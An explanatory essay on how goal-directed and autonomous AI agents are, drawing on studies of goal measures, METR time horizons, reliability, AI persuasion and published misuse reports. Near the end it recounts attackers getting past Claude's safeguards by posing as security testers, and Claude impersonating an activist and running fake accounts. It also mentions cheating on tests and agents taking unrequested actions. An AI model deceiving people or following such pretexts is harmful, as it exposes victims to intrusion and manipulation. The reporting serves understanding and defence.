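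Most models did not fully use their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. Most could estimate a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task, but did much worse when it was one step in a larger task, often because they took too few measurements. Prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat. Each model's scores were fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests that the formula measures something about the model and not just about one puzzle.

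These models are now far behind the best available, and the study left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they act, because they often made up the environment's replies. The scores should therefore not be taken to describe agents in late 2026. A working thermostat does everything it can to keep the room at the set temperature, so it would score 1 under the formula, higher than most of the language models did. The formula measures how fully a system uses its abilities, which is evidently not what makes a language model more impressive than a thermostat.

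### Looking for the plan inside the model

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs of a goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined this with tests of behaviour. They gave OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a maze and had it walk to a goal square one move at a time. The model attempted 300 mazes, ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, ten times each.

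The model chose the best move less often as the mazes grew larger and had more walls. But its results did not change significantly when the researchers rotated a maze, reflected it or swapped the start and the goal. This suggests that the model was finding a route to the goal and not just favouring certain directions.

Other mazes contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key about two thirds of the time. A system directed only at the goal square would have ignored the useless keys. The model may have learned from descriptions of games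 that keys are worth having, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small programs meant to reconstruct information from a neural network's activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, with approximate positions for the model and the goal. They also recovered plans several moves ahead. The model's moves broadly fitted this internal map. Errors in the map could explain some failures, because a move that is wrong in the real maze may be right according to the map. After the model had written out its reasoning, the probes recovered less information about the layout and more about the next move.

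This is better evidence of planning than behaviour alone, although a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. The study also covers only one fairly small model, which could always see the whole maze. Arghal and colleagues chose that set-up because language models, including leading ones, did badly when they could see only part of it.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Failures contain information about goals too. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's errors into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which differs from run to run. Suppose an agent has to leave exactly £100 in an account. If it always leaves £90, its error is all bias, and it behaves as if it were pursuing the wrong target. If it leaves £90 half the time and £110 the other half, its average is exactly right and its error is all variance. With squared errors, the total is 100 in both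 cases:

total error = bias² + variance

The study defines incoherence as variance divided by total error, so an agent whose error is all bias scores 0 and an agent whose error is all variance scores 1. It compares failures from bias to consistently pursuing a wrong objective, and failures from variance to industrial accidents.

The study examines the "hot mess theory" that the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023. He suggested that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, so a single goal describes them less well. The results partly support this. Models' failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning. But as models became more capable and made fewer errors overall, how their incoherence changed depended on the difficulty of the task.

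If failures on long tasks are mostly variance, the intentional stance will predict them poorly. But incoherence describes only an agent's errors. An agent that succeeds in 99 runs out of 100 and fails in one at random has an incoherence of 99 per cent, because nearly all of its error is variance. If its task were the mouse's choice between left and right, it would still have a MEG of 0.64, close to the maximum. Because a reliable agent can still fail incoherently, the study doesn't show that capable models lack goals.

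### Cheese-craving stones

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In some of its examples, the system cannot affect the outcome. One example replaces a mouse seeking cheese with a stone. The stone can't move, so its best possible behaviour is the same as random behaviour, and one might have to count it as craving cheese. Another example keeps the mouse but replaces the cheese with a black hole, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

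MEG handles the stone example well. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect, and Rajcic and Søgaard concede that this may resolve the example. They reply in a footnote that if every possible behaviour scores zero, then zero is also the maximum. This is true, but MEG measures evidence, so a score of zero means only that there is no evidence of goal pursuit. The mouse in the black hole example also scores zero, as long as all its moves lead to equally good results. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that this depends on how a researcher sets up the model, since falling in from the left could be counted as a different result from falling in from the right.

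Their question about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. A tennis player may want to win, or to win within an hour. The observed behaviour can fit all of these goals. MacDermott and colleagues met the same problem in their grid. When the target covered four squares, the perfect program always went to the nearest ones, so a goal that included only those squares described its behaviour better than the target it was optimising.

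Experiments can separate some of these descriptions. If researchers blocked the nearest squares and the program went on to the others, they would know that it had the wider goal. For the booking assistant, they could test whether it is after a room or only a message from the employee saying that she is happy, by creating a situation in which it can get one without the other. But someone has to think of each alternative before testing it, and there are always more. So researchers can know roughly what goal a system is pursuing without knowing exactly what it is.

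Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. Each mouse watches the other, and one that walks away from the cheese might be bluffing or might have a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's actions depend on what it expects the other to do, so the calculations grow exponentially with the number of decisions. This is a serious practical limit on measuring goal pursuit in AI agents, which often deal with people and other agents. Still, whether the mouse is after the cheese doesn't depend on whether anyone can finish the calculation, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

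They conclude that such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. Dennett would have accepted much of this, because the intentional stance was always about which description works. Some descriptions are still better than others, since someone who bets that the perfect mouse will go to the cheese will win every time.

### Agency as something people grant

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, object to the idea of measuring agency inside a single model. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another and to things, and that it varies with the observer and the setting. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". The grammar of some languages, including Samoan, can indicate whether a speaker regards someone as the active cause of an event, so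 anthropologists can use speech as a record of who counts as an agent and when. Timaite and Castelle also cite a study in which some people who talked to a chatbot described it as an agent and others did not.

They therefore consider it nonsense to claim that AI models have "increasing agency". They also think the claim is convenient for companies, because a company can blame its product for what the product does if the product is an agent.

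Part of this disagreement is about words. Timaite and Castelle connect agency with accountability, and people decide together whom to hold accountable. MacDermott and colleagues ask whether a goal predicts behaviour, and a mouse can head for the cheese whether or not anyone considers it responsible. Their score, measured in nats, does not determine legal liability. Both views can therefore be right, since a company may be fully to blame for a highly goal-directed system.

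Timaite and Castelle are more convincing when they object to looking at the model alone. The booking assistant's goal-directedness towards getting a room depends on its harness and tools as well as on the language model. One can still measure that combination, but a claim about how much agency a model has is incomplete without details of its tools, its instructions and the outcome in question.

### A boundary or only a scale

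Only Kenton and colleagues' definition gives a yes-or-no answer. If the design process is not counted, at least some AI agents meet the definition, while the printing press and the thermostat do not. A pricing algorithm that keeps learning also meets it, because it would find new prices if customers began to respond differently, and so does every publisher. Systems that meet the definition still differ in how readily they adapt. The simulated pricing programs learned only through very long trial and error, while an AI agent can sometimes adjust after reading one sentence.

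The other measures yield a probability, a number of nats or a fraction, and there is no mathematical reason to draw a line at 0.5 rather than 0.4. MacDermott and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since Dennett thought that agency came in degrees. Kenton and colleagues mention a stricter definition, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, that requires self-awareness, planning and flexibility, among other things. It would exclude thermostats, but each requirement is open to interpretation, and most also come in degrees.

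Goal-directedness therefore cannot by itself make AI agents different in kind from every earlier machine. But no earlier machine could take on so wide a range of objectives. A thermostat's objective is a temperature, and a feed's is whatever response its engineers chose to measure. A user can give an AI agent almost any objective that fits into a sentence, as Franklin could have done with an apprentice. MacDermott and colleagues point out that fully measuring the goal-directedness of such a system requires including the instruction. An assistant that books a room on Monday and cancels it on Tuesday looks aimless to an observer who hasn't seen the two requests.

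## How far current systems work without step-by-step direction

After a user gives an AI agent an objective, it may work alone for seconds or for hours. People call this autonomy, but they use the word for three things: how long a task the agent can finish, how long its users leave it alone, and how much of the plan it makes. The booking assistant did a job that might have taken the employee ten minutes, and she left it alone for perhaps twenty seconds. It chose every step after her request, but she had chosen the objective and details such as the screen and the time.

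How long a system runs unattended does not show how capable it is or how much it plans. A thermostat runs unattended for years without planning anything, while a highly capable coding agent hardly runs unattended at all if its owner insists on approving every command.

### The user's role at five levels

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by what their users still do. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. In its hypothetical example, one agent with the same model and tools receives the same request at every level, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

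| Level | User's role | How the work gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises documents on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks. The user can take over at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks the user which literature to pursue. The user can comment but may be unable to take over. |
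| 4 | Approver | The agent makes nearly all the decisions and stops only when it needs something like a password or a sign-off. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report. The user can read a log of its activity and switch it off. |

Only the user's role changes between levels, so Feng and colleagues conclude that developers choose how autonomous an agent is, and that greater capability doesn't automatically make it more autonomous. The booking assistant would be at level 4 if its owner made it ask before messaging a colleague, and at level 5 if the employee could only wait for the result.

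Engineers ranked automation in this way long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts Feng's levels, traces such scales to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. Full autonomy also predates language models. Robert Morris could neither steer nor stop his worm in 1988, so it went beyond Feng's level 5, which includes an off switch. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, states that fully autonomous AI agents are not yet in operation, but the top level of one scale it lists requires a system to perform all tasks without oversight, whereas Feng's level 5 requires only that the system do its current task without human help.

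### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known figures for how long a task agents can finish come from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. It then runs the agent six times on each task, scores the attempts automatically and checks suspicious successes for cheating.

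Finally, METR fits a curve that shows how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write it is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's 50 per cent horizon, and k controls how steeply the chance falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50 per cent horizon of 3.5 minutes. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 214 minutes, compared with 137 minutes on METR's earlier set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 at about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May at 16 hours or more. Between February and May, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated some recent values by up to a quarter.

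*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent estimates of the doubling time are shorter, such as the four months given in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A 50 per cent success rate is a low standard for most work. At 80 per cent, Mythos Preview's horizon was only about four hours. The curve gives the same result if h is 16 hours and k is 1:

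1 ÷ (1 + 4 ÷ 16) = 0.8

On that curve, the agent would succeed 99 per cent of the time only on tasks up to just under ten minutes long. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to estimate them and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. This figure is therefore only an illustration of how quickly tasks must get shorter as an employer demands a higher success rate.

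METR warned in May that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. To find where the curve crosses 50 per cent, METR needs some tasks that the agent usually completes and others that it usually fails. It had few tasks longer than 16 hours, so a handful of results could decide whether a model's horizon came out at 20 hours or 60. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks.

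The values are rough even below 16 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, recalculated them to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. But if METR's human testers were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as people normally differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 12 hours could be 5 hours or 28.

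Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found another problem. For these systems, a task that takes a person 30 minutes is barely harder than one that takes 2 minutes, but difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early progress less impressive than it looks on METR's chart, and the later progress more impressive.

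A 16-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long an agent works alone. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Its human testers are also new to each task, as a freelancer would be, and the instructions are clear enough for software to check the result, which is not true of much paid work.

### Shorter tasks in real companies

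OpenAI and Google have published success rates for agents that their own staff use. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam concludes from these rates that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment he made for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

Naam compares these figures with 80 per cent horizons estimated from a general index of AI capability. For OpenAI, the estimate is nearly nine hours, 33 times its real figure of 16 minutes. Some of this gap arises because the two figures are based on different people's working times. Naam acknowledges that an expert who knows the field might do METR's tasks up to ten times faster than METR's testers. At that speed, the expert would finish a nine-hour task in a little under an hour, still more than three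 times as long as 16 minutes. The nine-hour figure is also an extrapolation, not a METR measurement.

His main point still holds after these corrections. METR itself found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their scores dropped substantially when someone judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. Agents can probably finish some tasks that would take a newcomer a full working day, but they would often fall short on everyday work of that length.

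### How long people leave agents alone

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, provides the most detailed published data on how long users leave an agent alone. It covers Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A turn starts when Claude begins work and ends when Claude finishes, Claude asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell back somewhat.

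The increase was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that users were changing their habits as well as getting better software. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can switch this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run entirely without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

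Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic attributes this to users switching from checking every action in advance to watching for problems. That is plausible, but people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more adventurous from the start. Claude also stops on its own, most often to offer the user a choice between approaches. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

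Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic employees intervened per Claude session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, and Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These employees know the product unusually well, so other companies may not see the same improvement.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take a person nearly five hours with the length of actual turns, which was about 42 minutes even at the 99.9th percentile. But as Anthropic acknowledges, the first figure is human working time and the second is the agent's running time. If the agent works six times as fast as a person, it finishes a five-hour task in 50 minutes, which removes most of the gap.

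Anthropic was measuring its own product and has a commercial interest in people trusting that product with more work. The turn lengths come from recorded times and leave little room for interpretation. Its findings about task complexity and risk are weaker because Claude itself rated both.

### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what would count as finished. Claude made about 80 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

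Each user message led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Novices' messages led to about five actions and experts' to about twelve, so people who know what they want can apparently hand over more of the work at once. Expertise here meant knowledge of the task, not of programming, so an accountant who specified exactly how a script should reconcile two sets of books would count as an expert.

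The study leaves out sessions in which no person was typing, such as when another program started Claude. Anthropic says these are a substantial share of all activity. People presumably decide less in such sessions, so the study's division of decisions probably overstates how much users control overall.

AI companies also report how much of their own research they have automated. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an "automated research intern", which could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), over half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention. That figure excludes failed tasks, so if, for example, 60 per cent of such tasks succeeded, agents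 would have completed fewer than 30 per cent without help.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, so "leads" suggests more independence than Anthropic's definition does. Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading.

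METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 investigating AI research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises METR's report of 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But human researchers remained in control, and much of the gain came from their use of models as assistants. An organisation can therefore speed up its work a great deal while people still make most of the decisions. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

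### Two research papers that the experts rejected

Research often has no automatic check, so a researcher has to judge which ideas deserve more work and when to abandon one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could do this, using two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a model was working with.

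For each of two papers, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received the research question but not the findings. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. They gave one agent's paper 2 out of 6 and the other's 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction before the test expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, but this did not happen. Some of the agents' initial hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers.

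The agents failed at deciding what to do with these ideas. One had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, based on small experiments. They could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and many of these reviews contained the same criticisms that human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats rather than changing direction. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unused, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

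People intervened three times: to fix a bug in the harness, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for clearer writing. Only the bug fix concerned the engineering. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, and saw nearly all the same failures.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months on their own answers, which may have made them less receptive to other answers. Still, the agents' own reviewing program never accepted the drafts either, though it might have rejected anything. The experiment shows that agents in mid-2026 could choose sub-goals over several days, but chose them badly when the work required research judgement.

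Newer results are consistent with this. Newsroom America reports that in its November update, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, though they kept improving on tasks that software can check.

### Accuracy and reliability

Whether someone can safely leave an agent alone depends on more than how often it succeeds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates reliability from accuracy, which is the average success rate. A reliable agent gets similar results each time it repeats a task, still works after small changes to its instructions or tools, and can predict when it is likely to fail. The researchers also measure how serious its mistakes are, but leave this out of the overall score so that a good average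 doesn't hide rare but disastrous mistakes.

Suppose one booking assistant always succeeds with ordinary rooms and always fails with rooms that need a video link, and half of all requests are for a video link. Another assistant succeeds half the time with either sort of room. Both have an accuracy of 50 per cent. Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of results on each task as:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

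Here p is the share of attempts at that task that succeed. The first assistant has a p of 1 for ordinary rooms and 0 for video rooms, so its consistency is 1 for both. The second has a p of 0.5 for both, so its consistency is 0. If a person handled the video requests, the office could let the first assistant book ordinary rooms without supervision. Someone would have to check every booking the second assistant made.

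Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. One consisted of general tasks, such as finding information on the web, and the other simulated an airline's customer service. Newer models were much more accurate than older ones but only slightly more reliable overall. Agents often failed at tasks they had completed on another attempt. Most handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request, for instance from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan".

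The newest models improved in some areas: they broke the customer-service rules less often, and their stated confidence matched their success rates better. The study used only one harness per benchmark and 26 tasks in the airline test, so other set-ups could give different results.

Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. If its failures are independent, it has about a 35 per cent chance (0.9^10) of getting ten jobs in a row right. A programmer can catch an assistant's mistakes by reading each change before accepting it, but when an autonomous agent sends a refund to the wrong account, the customer finds out afterwards.

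### What people hand over

People now usually leave the steps to the agent. Anthropic's February study also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of them, though Anthropic could not see everything its customers did. People were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67 per cent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, as the supervisor who could check only 960 actions a day would find.

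Agents often choose sub-goals too, such as which hypothesis to test or which error to fix first, but the objective nearly always comes from a person. For example, some of the agents that Anthropic scored highest for autonomy were trading cryptocurrency "for profit generation", an aim that somebody had presumably given them. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. Agents have also taken actions that nobody asked them to take.

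Managers have always delegated steps and sub-goals to employees. If an agent merely takes over such work, it does nothing for the organisation that its staff did not already do, so unattended work does not by itself make AI agents different in kind. Agents differ more from earlier machines. The Morris worm ran without direction for longer than almost any Claude Code turn, but Morris had written its rules beforehand, while an agent works out many of its steps as it goes.

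An agent also makes more decisions when the user states the objective broadly. An agent told to "book a room with a screen for six people on Thursday at two" has little to decide, while one told to "organise the team's meetings" has to decide how often people meet, who attends and whose other appointments have to move. Users can therefore hand over many more decisions while still setting every objective themselves.

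## Who chooses the targets and the tactics

An agent told to win votes for a candidate would have far more decisions to make about people than one that books rooms. A campaign of persuasion involves at least five decisions: what it should achieve, whom to address, what to say to each person, how to interpret the response, and what to change as a result. Different people and machines can make each of them:

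| Decision | Broadcaster in the 1930s | Targeted advertising | Canvassing firm | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The aim | Ministry or owner | Advertiser | Client | Usually the user |
| The people addressed | Everyone within range | Advertiser picks categories, software picks individuals | Managers pick streets, canvassers pick doors | User, agent or both |
| The message for each | Staff write one for everybody | Advertiser supplies several, software picks one | Canvasser, working from a script | Agent |
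| Reading the response | Staff, from letters and local reports | Software counts clicks and purchases | Canvasser, on the doorstep | Agent, from each reply |
| Changing the approach | Staff, over days or weeks | Software shifts the spending, people write new advertisements | Canvasser, in the next sentence | Agent, in the next message |

The last column describes what an agent can do if its owner lets it. Advertising software works much like feed ranking, so it can find the people most likely to click but cannot answer their questions. An AI agent is most like a canvasser, because it can listen to an objection and try another argument, as canvassers have always done.

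OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam that combined several of these arrangements. The scam, very likely run from Cambodia, targeted Indonesian men. The scammers bought social media advertisements and chose keywords such as "golf", "yachts" and "fine dining". The advertisements led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and passed the men on to the messaging app Telegram, where human workers and automated replies pressed them for money. People chose the aim and the type of victim, advertising software found the individuals, and the chatbot wrote its own side of the first conversation. OpenAI thought the targeted advertising, an older technology, did much to draw victims in.

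### AI against debaters and canvassers

Experiments can test how well an AI agent does the canvasser's job. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with several groups of people. Paid participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale of 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a randomly assigned partner, and rated it again. They did not know whether the partner was human. A typical conversation had six exchanges and took 14 minutes. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing these ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

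The human persuaders included 132 ordinary online workers, 87 top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, 56 elite debaters and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations each. Most groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
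|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and showed them what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

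In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7p, and talking to Claude by about 21p.

The effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

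These participants had agreed to take part in a study and were talking to strangers by text. A canvasser may do better face to face, and a voter at home can leave the chat. The result is still strong evidence that AI can outperform skilled people at written persuasion.

This research is much weaker evidence that AI chooses targets and tactics. The researchers chose the aim of each conversation, and their software assigned the participants at random. They also set the models' strategy, which was to supply information in the policy conversations and to explain what a donation would achieve in the charity ones. The models only selected the facts and arguments for each message.

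### Adapting to the person or supplying more facts

Many people fear that an AI system will learn enough about each person to find the argument that persuades them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this and other possibilities in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), through three experiments involving 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues.

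In some conversations, the model received the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and some versions also used details such as age, gender and party. On average, this personalisation added only 0.43 points to the persuasive effect. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added much more, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to the person's own moral values or to draw out their experiences, two well-known methods from psychology and politics, worked less well than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

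The 2026 study supports the same conclusion. The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. The accuracy of the claims made little difference, and participants were largely unable to judge it.

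On this evidence, the AI's advantage resembles that of a better pamphlet. A well-funded party in 1930 could also have printed 37 claims in favour of a policy, some of them false. But its readers could not have asked the pamphlet a question, and there is some evidence that this makes a pamphlet less persuasive than a conversation. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with an AI was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Some of this difference probably comes from length. Six exchanges at 294 words a message come to nearly 1,800 words, so a fair comparison would need a written message about nine times as long.

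The small effect of personalisation doesn't settle the matter either, because it measures only the value of knowing about someone beforehand. In conversations without personalisation, participants could still raise their own objections and the model could still answer them, so both groups received the kind of adaptation that a good canvasser provides.

Another result from 2025 suggests that choosing among possible replies can make an AI system more persuasive, beyond the effect of adding more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. With openly available models, this made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims to each. Elsewhere in the study, each extra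 claim was associated with about 0.3 points of persuasion, so the added claims would explain only about 0.35 points. The chosen replies may have suited the individual or may have been better arguments for anybody.

Most of the AI's measured lead over experts therefore seems to come from supplying more information faster. When limited to human speed, it was about as persuasive as a well-prepared debater, so it showed no ability that debaters lack.

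### Who chose in the documented campaigns

AI companies' published accounts of misuse give some idea of how people and models divide the decisions in such campaigns. The best-known case involved espionage rather than persuasion. Anthropic detected it in September 2025 and made it public that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It attributed the campaign to a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. They got past Claude's safety training by posing as a firm testing its clients' defences. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation independently.

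People chose the organisations to attack, and Claude worked out many of the steps. Anthropic found a similar division of labour in ordinary programming with Claude. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent measures Claude's share of the work, not the importance of its decisions. A person can name a ministry as a target in a few seconds, but the rest of the attack depends on that choice.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Some of the later hacking operations ran for hours or days with little supervision, but Anthropic found that people were "still heavily involved in target selection". The report also describes nine influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion.

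In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking organiser used Claude to write scripts and posts for a radio station founded by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. The organiser supplied the topics and talking points. When the organiser asked for material naming real people as militants, so that the security forces would act against them, Claude refused, and the organiser used anonymous sources instead. Presenters at RTLM had read out names and number plates for a similar purpose. Apart from the refusal, Claude did much the same job as a scriptwriter at an ordinary propaganda station, and the transmitter was as passive as RTLM's.

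An operation in Bangladesh needed less human attention. One person wrote a program that had Claude invent news supporting the Awami League, a political party, in batches of 15 headlines and three longer stories. Another program scheduled the resulting videos well in advance. The operator chose the audience, rural supporters with limited literacy, and set the format of every batch. The system could then run unattended for long periods, but it had no evident way to adjust a story based on how viewers responded to the previous one.

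The agent had more freedom in an operation that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition group in exile. The operators told it to impersonate a real activist. It read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to learn his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. Files of standing instructions let the agent continue without a person directing each session. The operators still chose whom to impersonate, which largely determined whom the agent would talk to. A committee also approved material. But within a conversation, the agent read each reply and wrote the next message.

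In a commercial operation that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, the operators ran more than a hundred fake accounts on Facebook and X for paying clients. According to the AI Incident Database, Claude decided when and how the accounts would comment, like or share. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the network engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. The clients' interests determined what the network promoted, so Claude was choosing tactics to serve someone else's aim.

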